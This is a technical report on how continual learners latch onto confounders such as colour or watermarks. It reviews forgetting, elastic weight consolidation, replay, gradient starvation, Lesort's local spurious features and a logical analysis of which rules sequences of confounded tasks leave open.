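# Confounding in continual learning: how models trained on sequential data can learn the wrong causal factor

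## Learning from a sequence of tasks, and what a confounder is

Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of tasks, with limited or no access to data from earlier tasks. Lesort (2022), in *Continual Feature Selection*, gives the example of a classifier that has to tell cars from bikes, and whose first photographs happen to show only red cars and white bikes. Suppose the next batch shows blue cars and green bikes. A classifier that relies on colour can label both batches perfectly if it learns the new colours without forgetting the old ones, but it will still mistake a white car for a bike.

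Shape would have given the right answer in both batches and afterwards. Colour is a confounder in this example, and it changes from task to task. A model can adapt to each change, forget nothing, and still miss the ground-truth rule, which gives the correct label in every task.

### Forgetting and two remedies

A task is one stage of the sequence, with its own data distribution. The labels may stay the same throughout, as they do with cars and bikes. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) calls this variant domain-incremental learning, as opposed to class-incremental learning, where later tasks add new classes.

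Neural networks do badly at either variant, for a reason unrelated to colour. Training on task 2 changes the weights to reduce the error on task 2 without preserving the values task 1 needs, so accuracy on task 1 collapses. Researchers in the 1980s at first expected the damage to be mild because they thought many small weight changes would mostly cancel out. In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen showed that the damage was severe, and they called the forgetting catastrophic because it was so much worse than forgetting in people. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that the same network learns both tasks when examples of the two alternate during training, so lack of capacity does not explain the forgetting.

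Replay builds on that last fact by storing some examples from earlier tasks in a replay buffer and mixing them into current training. The loss is then the sum of the losses on current and replayed data. A small buffer can be enough because retaining a solution takes less training than finding it.

The other common remedy keeps no old data and penalises changes to important weights. Its best-known form is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. After task A has left each weight $\theta_i$ at a value $\theta_i^{\text{old}}$, training on task B minimises

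$$L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,\bigl(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}}\bigr)^2 .$$

Here $L_B$ is the ordinary loss on task B, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts against the new one. Each weight hangs on a spring that pulls it back to its old value, and $F_i$ is the stiffness of the spring. The stiffness comes from the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) writes as

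$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_i}\log p(y\mid x,\theta)\right)^2\right],$$

with the average running over the data of the old task. A weight scores high if a small nudge to it would noticeably change the probability that the model gives to the correct labels.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels in a different fixed order for each task. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Equal stiffness for all weights preserved the first task much better but left too little freedom to learn the second. Stiffness in proportion to $F_i$ let the network learn the second task while retaining the first. *SPARS* (2026), which proposes a related method, criticizes conventional penalties like this one for treating the importance of each weight independently of the others.

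### Joint and cumulative training

Two baselines show how much performance a model loses by learning the tasks in sequence. Joint training fits a fresh model to the data from all tasks at once. Cumulative training goes through the tasks in order but keeps all earlier data, so its last stage uses the same data as joint training.

Researchers usually treat cumulative training, in which the learner keeps all the data it has seen, as the upper bound for continual learning. If forgetting comes from missing data, such a learner should not forget. Cumulative training amounts to replay with an unlimited buffer, so a method that stores a hundred images is unlikely to outperform it. This argument assumes that the order in which the data arrived no longer matters once the learner has all of it.

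Busch, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Where is the Truth?*, give a reason to doubt that assumption. They trained a standard image network (ResNet-18) on pictures of arctic foxes and jellyfish, then added broccoli and snowmobiles, then tiger sharks and tree frogs. Each class has pictures dominated by one color, which is white, blue or green. This cumulative training reached 89.3% accuracy, averaged over five runs, while joint training with the same model and settings reached 91.7%.

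Their explanation is that the early stages taught the network to rely on colour and that the later data did not fully undo this. That may be right, but this experiment cannot establish it. Van de Ven and colleagues, who are not discussing confounders, remark that continued training on old and new data together often gives unsatisfactory results, which is why companies tend to retrain from scratch. Some of the 2.4 points could therefore come from starting with an already trained network. Separating the two effects requires tasks in which the experimenter controls the confounders.

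### Two meanings of "confounder"

In causal statistics the typical question is whether an exposure $A$, say a drug, changes an outcome $Y$, say recovery. A confounder $C$ is, in the simplest case, a common cause of the two:

$$A \leftarrow C \rightarrow Y$$

If age influences both who takes the drug and who recovers, then taking the drug is correlated with recovery even when the drug has no effect. Comparing people of the same age removes the correlation that age creates, because it blocks the "back-door path" from the drug $A$ back through age $C$ to recovery $Y$.

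Confounders are hard to define in general. Epidemiologists traditionally called a variable a confounder if it precedes the exposure, is associated with it, and is also associated with the outcome among people with the same exposure. In *On the definition of a confounder*, VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013) explain that this definition fails because adjusting for some such variables creates bias where there was none. They propose that a confounder is a member of a set of pre-exposure variables where adjusting for the whole set removes the confounding and no smaller part of the set would be enough.

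Machine-learning papers often mean something else. Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, show the difference on a well-known set of bird photographs, where waterbirds mostly appear in front of water and landbirds in front of land:

$$\text{background} \leftarrow \text{characteristics of the bird} \rightarrow \text{label}$$

If a confounder is a common cause, the confounder in this graph is the bird's own appearance and abilities, which a classifier ought to use. Many machine-learning authors would instead call the background the confounder, and a classifier ought not to rely on that.

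The loose sense does not require a common cause. If a photographer happened to sign only the pictures of waterbirds, the signature would predict the label by an accident of data collection, and the red cars may be a similar accident. Steinmann and colleagues therefore recommend keeping "confounder" for the causal sense. The advice is sensible, but Busch and colleagues use the word loosely, and the idea of continual confounding depends on their usage. From here on, "confounder" means a spurious feature that is sufficient to solve a task.

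A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but not in the data on which the model will be used. It need not solve the task. If three quarters of the cars were red, colour would be a spurious feature but not a confounder. Whether a feature is spurious also depends on the model's purpose, since a model meant to classify habitats should use the water. A shortcut is a trained model's use of a spurious feature. Training on the same photographs can produce one network that takes the shortcut and another that doesn't, and accuracy on similar photographs will not distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires an unconfounded test set, in which the confounders carry no information about the label.

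*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a more formal definition. It splits the input into a core part and a spurious part, where the spurious part adds information about the target beyond the core part during training but not during deployment. This definition suits noisy problems but excludes the cars and bikes example. Shape already determines the label there, so colour adds no information, yet a network can still rely on colour. The looser definition covers that case. Steinmann and colleagues likewise insist that a correlation can be perfect and still be spurious.

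### Why training finds the easy feature first

The training loss falls when the model predicts the correct labels, whichever features it uses to do so. When colour and shape both predict the label, what the model learns depends on which of them gradient descent picks up first, and learning that feature slows the learning of the other.

With two classes and the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient from each example includes the factor $1/(1+e^m)$, where $m$ is the margin by which the model favours the correct label. At $m=0$ the factor is 0.5. Once colour alone has brought the margin to 5, it is about 0.007, roughly 75 times smaller. The factor applies to every weight, so the weights that might have learned shape get almost no signal from that example.

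*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation, in a setting where frequent features hold back the learning of rare ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues defined it formally in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). Write $s_i$ for the strength of feature $i$ in the training data and $z_j^*$ for the trained network's response to feature $j$. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if $dz_j^*/d(s_i^2) < 0$, meaning that strengthening feature $i$ weakens the response to feature $j$. They proved, for two classes and very wide networks that behave almost linearly in their weights, that a stronger feature starves a weaker one when the learning of the two is coupled.

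They also trained a small network on points in a plane where separating the classes required both coordinates, then shifted the points slightly so that one coordinate sufficed. The network stopped using the other coordinate. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different optimiser all failed to make the network use it again.

A newer proof, in LaBonte and Muthukumar's *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026), does not use the near-linear approximation. It covers a two-layer network trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent. The true label depends on whether two inputs have opposite signs, so neither input alone predicts it. A third input agrees with the label in most examples. The network learns the third input first, and exponentially fast. As the number of inputs grows, the network's accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the third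 input agrees with the label and to 0% where it disagrees. This happens with roughly the amount of data that would be enough to learn the true rule if the third input were absent.

The proof requires the share of disagreeing examples to shrink towards zero. The authors have preliminary evidence that if the share stays fixed, the network eventually learns the true rule but also keeps the spurious feature. A fully confounded task has no disagreeing examples to help the network learn the true rule.

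Ease probably doesn't fully explain why networks learn shortcuts. Steinmann and colleagues cite work in which networks took shortcuts that were no easier than the intended solution, and noise in the relevant features also affects which solution a network learns. *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning* (2025) notes that, in a sequence of tasks, a spurious cue can speed up learning while suppressing the gradients for more informative features, so the usual accuracy and transfer scores can be mistaken for progress.

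### How a confounder can vary over the sequence

Suppose again that colour solves task 1, with red for cars and white for bikes. Later tasks can treat this confounder in several ways:

- It stays constant. Cars are red and bikes white in every task, no training example ever contradicts the colour rule, and the failure appears only in use.
- Another confounder replaces it at each task. Blue now marks the cars and green the bikes, or the cars all stand on asphalt and the bikes on grass. Each task has an easy answer of its own.
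- It is absent later. No red or white vehicle turns up again, so the old rule goes untested and the model can keep it at no cost.
- It is present later but uninformative. Red and white vehicles of both kinds appear, and on these the old rule is right about half the time.

Each task in a sequence can have a different confounder. When the confounder changes from red to asphalt, red vehicles may disappear from the data or keep appearing among both cars and bikes. Busch and colleagues built one set of tasks on each pattern. They call the first set "disjoint", because each confounder appears only in its own task, and the second "strict", because a confounder may also appear in other tasks with either label. Under the second pattern, the model sees red bikes, which are evidence against the colour rule. Lesort uses the term "local spurious feature" for a feature that predicts the label within one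 task but not over the whole sequence.

### What a weight penalty protects

EWC computes each weight's importance from the model as it stands after task 1. If that model recognises cars by their colour, EWC will rate the weights that encode colour as important. Lesort concluded in 2022 that Fisher information will assign high importance to weights that use spurious features, and that the penalty will then make those weights harder to correct.

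A made-up network with four weights shows how uneven the estimate can be. Its score for "car" is $a_c w_c c + a_s w_s s$, where $c$ is $+1$ for red and $-1$ for white, and $s$ is $+1$ for the shape of a car and $-1$ for that of a bike. Suppose training on task 1 ended with both colour weights at 2 and both shape weights at 0.1. The slope of the log-likelihood is proportional to $a_c$ for $w_c$ and to $a_s$ for $w_s$, and the remaining factors are equal in size. Squaring the slopes makes $F$ for $w_c$ $(2/0.1)^2 = 400$ times as large as $F$ for $w_s$. The shape weights can still grow, so the penalty does not rule out the true rule, but it holds the colour rule in place, and the network would recognise a white car only if the shape term became larger than the colour term.

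Unlike the penalty, which preserves only what the model learned, replay keeps old photographs in a buffer. Those photographs still show the shape of every red car in them, even if the model did not learn to use shape when it first trained on them.

A model therefore sometimes needs to forget. Lesort observes that many continual-learning methods try never to raise the loss on past tasks, although that loss may have to rise temporarily for a model to move from a colour rule to a shape rule. It would also be hard to exempt only the part of the network responsible for the shortcut from the penalty. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that shortcuts in image networks are spread over all the layers, with shallow layers mostly encoding the spurious feature and deep layers mostly losing the core feature.

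Lesort's point about the penalty is based on the formula, and the experimental evidence so far does not quite match it. When Busch and colleagues trained a model with EWC on confounded image tasks, it did about as badly on unconfounded data as a model trained with plain sequential training. But its accuracy on the earlier tasks also fell, to between 49% and 67%, where guessing gives 50%. If the penalty had kept the model relying on the old confounders, that accuracy would have stayed high. One possible reason it fell is that $F_i$ shrinks as the model grows confident. In the four-weight network, which gives the correct label a probability of 98%, even the colour weights have an $F$ of only about 0.001. Unless $\lambda$ is very large, a penalty that weak will not stop a new confounder from replacing the old one.

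## Features that predict the label only within one task

When every car in a batch of photographs is red, nothing in the batch reveals whether colour or shape will go on predicting the label. In his 2022 paper, Lesort therefore classifies features by where they predict it: in the current task, over the whole sequence, and in the test data. The classification needs only one condition. Write $c(\mathcal{D},z,y)$ for how strongly feature $z$ goes together with class $y$ in a set of labelled images $\mathcal{D}$. The feature is discriminative for $y$ in $\mathcal{D}$ if

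$$c(\mathcal{D},z,y)\gg c(\mathcal{D},z,y')\quad\text{for every other class } y' \text{ in } \mathcal{D}.$$

Lesort first took $c$ to be the share of a class's images that contain the feature, and later a correlation. Shares are easier to follow. If all the cars are red and none of the bikes are, red has a share of 1 among cars and 0 among bikes, so it is discriminative for cars. Checking the condition on three sets of data gives four types of feature:

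| Type of feature | Current task | Whole sequence | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | yes | yes | yes |
| Spurious | yes | yes | no |
| Local | yes | either | either |
| Local spurious | yes | no | no |

Any feature that predicts the label in the current task is called "local". Partway through a sequence of tasks, a learner can establish only that its features are local, because whether they are good depends on data it has not yet seen.

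A local spurious feature meets the condition in its own task $\mathcal{T}_t$ but not over the whole sequence $\mathcal{C}_T$. It takes only one other class to break the condition:

$$c(\mathcal{C}_T,z,y)\not\gg c(\mathcal{C}_T,z,y'')\quad\text{for some class } y''\neq y \text{ in the sequence}.$$

The class $y''$ can come from the same task as $y$ or from a later one.

### Partial access to the data is enough

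*Spurious Features in Continual Learning* (Lesort, 2023) gives an example with two tasks. The first has blue cars and yellow bikes, the second has yellow cars and blue bikes, and the test data contain cars and bikes in both colours. Within each task, colour alone is enough to tell cars from bikes. Over both tasks together, half of the cars and half of the bikes are blue, as in the test data.

Colour misleads the learner here without any shift between training and test data. A learner trained on both tasks together would find colour useless, so the error arises only because the tasks arrive one at a time. An ordinary spurious feature causes errors only when there is a shift. For example, if all the training photographs show red cars and white bikes, and all the vehicles in the test data are blue, even complete access to the training data would not reveal that the colour rule is spurious.

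In the example from the start of this report, red cars and white bikes are followed by blue cars and green bikes. By Lesort's definition, these colours are ordinary spurious features rather than locally spurious ones, even though each appears in only one task. Over both tasks together, half of the cars are red and none of the bikes are, so red still predicts "car", and a rule based on all four colours labels every training photograph correctly. The difference matters in practice because old photographs would expose the blue-and-yellow rule but not the four-colour rule.

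New classes can also make a feature locally spurious. Wheels separate cars from cats in one task, but when a later task adds trucks, wheels no longer separate cars from every other class. They become locally spurious for cars, even though they still distinguish cars from cats and a good classifier would keep using them alongside other features. The definition therefore covers features that are useful but insufficient on their own, as well as features that become worthless, like the one in the blue-and-yellow example. It is a strict definition, because in a data set with 200 bird species, few single features would separate one species from all the others.

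A learner can try to remove spurious features by dropping any feature that does not last from task to task. Lesort explains that this is safe if the good features are visible in every task and the spurious ones are noise, with no bearing on any class. If some tasks lack a good feature, its disappearance does not show that it is spurious. And a colour that misleads for cars may be informative for another class, in which case a learner that ignores colour altogether will do worse on that class. Lesort thinks that a sequence of tasks with both problems may be unsolvable.

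### Coloured squares in ten tasks

Lesort built SpuriousCIFAR2, a sequence of ten tasks, to measure how changing spurious features affect continual learners. It merges the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, into two classes, means of transport (cars, trucks, ships, aeroplanes and horses) and everything else (birds, cats, dogs, deer and frogs). For each task, Lesort drew two random colours, one per class, and placed a 2 × 2 pixel square of the matching colour at a random position in each training image. The photographs are the same in every task and only the colours change, so the true rule always holds. The test photographs have no squares.

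Lesort varied the share of images that have a square (25, 50, 75 or 100%), which he calls the correlation between square and label. Even at 25%, every square indicates the correct class, but a network can label the images without a square only from the object. The squares are sufficient to solve the task only at 100%, so they are confounders in the sense used here only at that level.

At that level, a network trained on the first task labelled photographs that contained the squares almost perfectly. Without the squares, its accuracy was close to 50%, no better than guessing. It had learned to rely on the square, which covered four of the image's 1,024 pixels, instead of the object. During the following tasks, the network sometimes reached a good solution, judging by its accuracy on the test photographs, but then lost it.

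Lesort compared several ways of training through the ten tasks. Fine-tuning simply trains on each task in turn. Replay uses a buffer of 100 images per class. He also combined replay with five methods from research on generalising to unfamiliar data:

- invariant risk minimisation (IRM)
- two methods that add an information bottleneck (IB-ERM and IB-IRM)
- group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO)
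- spectral decoupling, which Pezeshki and colleagues designed against gradient starvation

Such methods usually need data from several environments at once, and the replayed images stood in for the earlier environments.

When every image contained a square, IB-ERM, GroupDRO and spectral decoupling did better than fine-tuning and plain replay, while IRM and IB-IRM did badly. All of these methods averaged below 70% accuracy, whereas a network trained on the same two classes without squares reached 96.73%.

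Because accuracy was so unstable, Lesort averaged the test accuracies after each of the ten tasks instead of reporting only the last one. The average therefore includes the stage at which a network has seen only one pair of colours, so it reflects both how good a method eventually becomes and how long it takes. For example, a method that scored 50% after the first task and 72% after every later one would average 69.8%. The results also varied a lot between runs.

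Plain replay's failure here is unsurprising. Unless two of the random colours clash, a buffer with images from all ten tasks contains no photograph that contradicts the squares, so a network can fit every image by learning twenty colours. Each colour appears in only a tenth of its class's images, so on its own it is a weak predictor over the whole sequence, with a correlation of about 0.23 with the label. Lesort's condition sets no threshold for what counts as discriminative. But the twenty colours together predict the label perfectly, so the squares behave like ordinary spurious features, which is how Lesort treats them.

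The ranking changed once some images had no square. When 75% or fewer of the images had one, fine-tuning and plain replay did best, and the specialised methods offered no advantage. Lesort argues that even fine-tuning can work here because every task contains everything a network needs to learn the true rule. Gradient starvation would also predict this result, since a network that relies on the squares still makes large errors on images without them.

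Lesort also tried limiting which classes of photograph appeared in each task, with squares on 75% of the photographs. In the most extreme version, a task contained only one original class on each side, such as cars against deer. This made little difference to final performance. Lesort suggests that replay brings the missing classes back, but that can't be the full explanation, because fine-tuning replays nothing and was still one of the two best methods.

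### Pre-training helped and dropout did not

When every image had a square, starting from a network already trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, greatly improved replay. Lesort interprets this to mean that such a network has learned to ignore meaningless squares. Another possibility is that it already recognises objects, so the squares no longer have the advantage of being easier to learn. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, and either way the remedy depends on having trustworthy data for the first round of training. It would probably help less if the spurious feature had been useful in that earlier training, as the colour of an animal might be.

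Dropout switches off a random part of the network during training, which is meant to make it use more features. Lesort tried rates of 25, 50 and 75% just before the last layer and saw no improvement. Pezeshki and colleagues had also seen none in their small network. Spectral decoupling, another method meant to make a network use more features, helped, but not enough.

Lesort himself advises against using SpuriousCIFAR2 as a benchmark for robustness, because anyone who knows about the squares can remove them with simple processing. A better test would have spurious features that are easy to learn but hard to detect or ignore. Adding squares is still useful when researchers need to know exactly where the shortcut is. *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning* (2025) also adds artificial visual cues that correlate with the labels, to study what happens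 to different kinds of knowledge when separately trained models are merged.

### Losing accuracy without forgetting anything

To study local spurious features, Lesort used unaltered photographs and relied on new classes to make old features insufficient. He split CIFAR-10 and three other collections, one each of pets, flowers and birds, into five tasks each, with no class in more than one task. Each CIFAR-10 task had two classes.

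A pre-trained network turns each photograph into a vector $z$, and this part never changes. On top of it, each task has its own "head", a linear layer that gives class $i$ the score

$$o_i = A_i\cdot z + b_i .$$

During training, only the classes of the current task compete with each other. When the task ends, Lesort freezes the task's weights $A_i$ and biases $b_i$, so later training cannot make the network forget.

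He then tested the same weights in two ways. In the multi-head test, the network was given the task each photograph came from and chose among that task's classes. In the single-head test, it had to choose among all the classes, and its accuracy was much lower.

Part of the gap arises simply because choosing among ten classes is harder than choosing between two. Random guessing gets 10% right instead of 50%. To estimate this effect, Lesort used a nearest-mean classifier, which stores the average vector $z$ of each class and assigns a photograph to the class with the closest average. Because this classifier weighs all features equally, he reasoned that its gap must come from the difference in difficulty alone. Its gap was much smaller than the linear layer's.

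Another possible cause is that some heads end up with longer weight vectors or larger biases than others, so their classes are predicted too often. Lesort tested this with a weight-normalised layer, in which every $A_i$ has length 1 and there is no bias, and got results similar to those of the ordinary linear layer. He concluded that the rest of the gap comes from local spurious features, meaning that each head relied on features that separate the classes of its own task but not the classes of the whole sequence.

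If so, some of what researchers measure as forgetting is poor feature selection. They commonly measure forgetting as the drop in accuracy on an old task from its best value. In the frozen-head experiment, the network's accuracy on old photographs can drop as new classes arrive, even though all the weights it learned for the old photographs are intact.

### Other explanations for the gap

The experiment shows that accuracy can drop without forgetting. It is less certain that the choice of features causes the drop, because the heads were trained separately and nothing in that training made their scores comparable.

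Suppose that, for a photograph of a car, the first head gives "car" a score of 2 and "aeroplane" −2, while the second head gives "bird" 3 and "cat" 1. The single-head answer is "bird", because it has the highest score across both heads. Lowering both of the second head's scores by 2 would not change how it chooses between birds and cats, but it would change the single-head answer for this photograph to "car".

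Training provides no pressure to make that correction. With two classes, the training loss depends only on the difference

$$o_1-o_2=(A_1-A_2)\cdot z+(b_1-b_2).$$

Adding the same vector $v$ to $A_1$ and $A_2$ leaves this difference unchanged but shifts both scores by $v\cdot z$ relative to the other heads' scores. The gradients for $A_1$ and $A_2$ are equal and opposite, so plain gradient descent leaves their sum at its initial value, even if the head separates cars from aeroplanes by the right features.

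Weight normalisation removes only part of the problem. Two vectors of length 1 with difference $d$ have an average $m$ perpendicular to $d$. When $z$ has three or more dimensions, $m$ can rotate around $d$ without changing the vectors' lengths or their difference. This rotation leaves the training loss the same but changes the comparison with other heads. Similar results for the two layers therefore rule out unequal lengths and biases as the main cause, but not a lack of coordination between the heads.

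An earlier experiment suggests that this kind of problem can be large. Lesort, George and Rish (2021), in *Continual learning in Deep Neural Networks*, studied last layers on top of frozen networks and described "interference", where the weight vectors of two similar classes come to respond to each other's images. In one test, they trained on all fifty classes of a collection of filmed objects at once. An ordinary linear layer reached 76.3% accuracy. When each update changed only the weights of the correct class, average accuracy fell to 27.3% and varied enormously between runs. With weight normalisation, the same restriction lowered accuracy from 77.0% to 31.2%.

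No feature could be locally spurious in that test, since all the data were available throughout. The comparison is imperfect, because in the frozen-head experiment the classes within a task do compete during training. But the test shows that uncoordinated weight vectors can ruin accuracy by themselves, even with weight normalisation.

The nearest-mean control has a related weakness, because it differs from the linear layer in two ways. It selects no features, and its scores are already comparable across tasks because they are distances to averages in one shared space. Either difference could produce a smaller gap.

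A sharper control would keep the heads frozen and use a few images from all the tasks to fit one vector and one bias for each head, shared by all its classes. For any given image, these would shift all of a head's scores by the same amount, so decisions within a task would not change. If most of the lost accuracy came back, the features chosen within each task must have been usable, and the heads lacked a way to compare tasks. If it did not, Lesort's explanation would be much stronger.

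A broader version of Lesort's claim can be defended. The heads lack comparable scores because they were trained on only part of the data, and partial access also makes features locally spurious. In the abstract of an early version, Lesort wrote that he had proved local spurious features to be a major cause of lost performance. In the conclusion, he wrote that they seem to play a major role, which fits the evidence better. He repeated the claim about a major role in the four-page version of 2023, which contains no experiments.

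### How much accuracy the missing features cost

Soutif-Cormerais, Masana and colleagues (2021) had already measured a closely related problem in *On the importance of cross-task features for class-incremental learning*. They distinguish features that separate classes within a task from features that separate classes of different tasks. Their illustration also uses colour and shape: colour is enough for each task on its own, but shape is necessary for all the tasks together.

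Researchers trained two versions of a network with replay on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks. One learned to distinguish all the classes seen so far, and the other only the classes within each task, so nothing encouraged the second to learn features that separate tasks. They then froze everything except the last layer and retrained that layer on a balanced set of stored images from all the classes. This step gives both versions comparable scores, which the heads in Lesort's experiment lacked.

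When the networks could keep all earlier images, they reached 66.8% and 56.6% respectively. The missing features lowered the scores by about 10 percentage points, and by about 15 with twenty tasks. So the problem Lesort describes remains after the scores are made comparable.

The version trained within tasks had a larger loss, falling from 56.6% to 34.8% with only 20 stored images per class. Features that separate tasks cannot explain that drop, because neither result came from training on them. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues think the main reason is weaker transfer between tasks. With few old images, a network learns less from one task that would help it with another.

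They also support Lesort's point about forgetting. The usual measure compares accuracy on old images at different times, even though the number of classes to choose from grows from 10 to 100. They proposed a cumulative measure that keeps the difficulty constant. To test forgetting of the first three tasks, for example, it lets the network choose only among the classes in those tasks, however many it has learned since. With 20 stored images per class, average forgetting was 28.8 points by the usual measure and 0.4 by the cumulative one.

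Most of the apparent forgetting in that experiment therefore came from the question getting harder, not from lost knowledge. These networks used replay, which is designed to prevent forgetting, so the result does not show that forgetting is generally harmless. It also does not show that poor features caused the apparent forgetting, because even a network with good features makes more mistakes when it has more classes to choose from.

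### Replay as a remedy

Lesort calls replay an excellent solution to local spurious features, though one that takes more computation as the number of tasks grows. Replay approximates joint training, so a feature that predicts the label in only one task is no longer useful. In the example with blue and yellow vehicles, mixing a few old photographs of blue cars with the new ones of blue bikes would contradict the colour rule. When tasks bring new classes and old classes never return, replay is also the only way to check old features against new data.

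However, training across tasks helps only if the buffer is large enough. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues found that it outperformed training within tasks when the buffer held ten or more images per class. With five, it gave no advantage, and in the sequence of twenty tasks it did slightly worse (12.5% against 15.1%).

Capitani, Bonicelli and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unbiased Continual Learning*, also find that biases in the training data can seriously impair continual learners by leading them to rely on shortcuts. Replay may not be enough once a network has learned a shortcut, since even cumulative training fell short of joint training in the experiments of Busch and colleagues.

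## When a sequence of tasks determines the true rule

Old data can reveal a confounder only if the tasks, taken together, are inconsistent with it as the rule for the label. This depends on the data alone, so it can be determined before training a network. Busch and colleagues did so with elementary logic for sequences in which the same yes-or-no label applies throughout and only the confounder changes.

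In an early version of their paper, Busch and colleagues describe a wildlife biologist who trains a model on animal photographs from the internet. All the huskies stand in snow, so the model learns to identify them by the snow. To correct this with further training, the biologist asks colleagues for photographs of animals with and without snow. But the husky photographs all come from one colleague, whose pictures all have a watermark. Similar watermarks appeared in the first collection, but on all kinds of animals, so they didn't mislead the model. The model can solve the first task by detecting snow and the second by detecting watermarks, but neither feature works for both tasks.

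### What a single task leaves open

Let $g$ be the ground-truth rule, which is true of an image if it shows a husky. Let $c_t$ be true if the image contains the confounder of task $t$, and let $r$ be true if the trained model answers "husky". The symbols $\wedge$, $\vee$ and $\neg$ mean "and", "or" and "not", and $x\le y$ means that $y$ is true whenever $x$ is.

If the confounder solves task $t$ as well as the true rule does, every positive example satisfies both $g$ and $c_t$, and every negative example satisfies neither. Suppose the task contains every kind of image that fits this description. A model that makes no errors on it must then obey

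$$g\wedge c_t\;\le\; r\;\le\; g\vee c_t .$$

The lower bound requires the model to label every husky in snow as "husky". The upper bound allows that label only if the image contains a husky or snow, so the model must not give it to a cat on a lawn. The task contains no huskies without snow and no other animals in snow, so it doesn't constrain how the model labels those images.

The two open cases, a husky without snow and snow without a husky, leave four possible rules: "husky", "snow", "husky and snow", and "husky or snow". All four classify every image in the task correctly, so more photographs of the same kind can't distinguish them. Later tasks can't either if their confounder is also snow, because they leave the same two cases open.

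### Confounders that return with either label

The strict design puts no restriction on the confounders of other tasks. Watermarks can appear in the first task on huskies and cats alike, and snow can do the same in the second. A model that solves all $T$ tasks has to obey all the lower bounds and all the upper bounds at once:

$$(g\wedge c_1)\vee\dots\vee(g\wedge c_T)\;\le\; r\;\le\;(g\vee c_1)\wedge\dots\wedge(g\vee c_T).$$

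Since $g$ occurs in every term, it can move outside the brackets, as a common factor does in ordinary algebra:

$$g\wedge(c_1\vee\dots\vee c_T)\;\le\; r\;\le\; g\vee(c_1\wedge\dots\wedge c_T).$$

The model must now answer "husky" for every husky that appears with at least one of the confounders. It can mistake another animal for a husky only if all the confounders are present. If the confounders are snow and watermarks, the model can still be wrong only about huskies with neither and other animals with both.

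The snow rule fails on the second task, which contains watermarked huskies on grass and unmarked cats in snow. The watermark rule fails on the first task because that task also contains counterexamples. The data must include such images to rule out both shortcuts, but the strict design only allows confounders to appear in other tasks and does not require it. If only a handful of photographs in the first task had watermarks, a model could get nearly all of that task right by classifying any image with snow or a watermark as a husky.

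### Confounders that stay in their own task

In the disjoint design, a confounder appears only in the positive examples of its own task. The positive examples of task $t$ satisfy $g$ and $c_t$ and contain no other confounder, and the negative examples in all tasks contain no confounder at all. The joint bounds are much looser:

$$g\wedge(\text{exactly one } c_t)\;\le\; r\;\le\; g\vee(c_1\vee\dots\vee c_T).$$

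The model must recognise a husky if exactly one confounder is present. It may call any other animal a husky if at least one confounder is present.

In their derivation, Busch and colleagues state the single-task bounds $g\wedge c_t\le r\le g\vee c_t$ for both designs, but they hold only in the strict design. A model can solve a disjoint task regardless of how it classifies a husky in snow that also has a watermark, because no training image shows one. The joint bounds above are still correct because they follow directly from the images in each task.

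The loose upper bound allows the model to ignore the animal and answer "husky" whenever the image contains any confounder seen so far. After the first task, this is the snow rule. In the second task, every husky has a watermark and no other animal does, so the model can add "or a watermark" to the rule and classify every image correctly. Neither condition causes errors on the other task, because the first task has no watermarks and the second has no snow. The model can keep adding confounders for any number of tasks without forgetting any earlier task or looking at the animal.

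Such a rule scores 50% on an unconfounded test set with equal numbers of both classes. Joint training doesn't prevent a model from learning the rule, because it also correctly classifies the combined training data from all the tasks.

### Counting the rules that remain

Counting the rules that each design allows shows how the designs differ. With three confounders, every image has one of 16 combinations of values for $(g,c_1,c_2,c_3)$, where 1 means true and 0 means false. For example, $(1,0,0,0)$ is a husky with no confounder. A rule gives one of two answers for each combination, so there are $2^{16}=65{,}536$ possible rules. Each combination that appears in the training data fixes one answer and halves the number of rules that fit the data.

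The first strict task contains the four combinations with $g=c_1=1$ and the four with $g=c_1=0$. It doesn't determine the answers for the other eight, so $2^8=256$ rules fit. The second task determines the answers for four more combinations, $(1,0,1,0)$, $(1,0,1,1)$, $(0,1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0,1)$. The third determines them for $(1,0,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$. A disjoint sequence starts with two combinations, $(1,1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,0,0)$, and each later task adds one.

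| Tasks seen | Strict: rules that fit | Of these, rules that ignore $g$ | Disjoint: rules that fit | Of these, rules that ignore $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 1 | 16,384 | 64 |
| 2 | 16 | 0 | 8,192 | 32 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 4,096 | 16 |

In the strict design, "snow" is the only rule that ignores the animal and fits task 1. Two tasks are enough to exclude every rule that ignores the animal. In the disjoint design, 16 such rules fit all three tasks, including "any confounder" and "exactly one confounder". They give the same answers in training but differ on images with several confounders, which never appear in the training data.

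The four strict survivors agree on 14 of the 16 combinations:

| Rule | Husky with no confounder | Other animal with all three confounders |
|---|---|---|
| $g$ | husky | other |
| $g\wedge(c_1\vee c_2\vee c_3)$ | other | other |
| $g\vee(c_1\wedge c_2\wedge c_3)$ | husky | husky |
| $\bigl(g\wedge(c_1\vee c_2\vee c_3)\bigr)\vee(c_1\wedge c_2\wedge c_3)$ | other | husky |

The last rule is equivalent to a weighted vote. The animal counts for two votes and each confounder for one, and three votes are enough for "husky".

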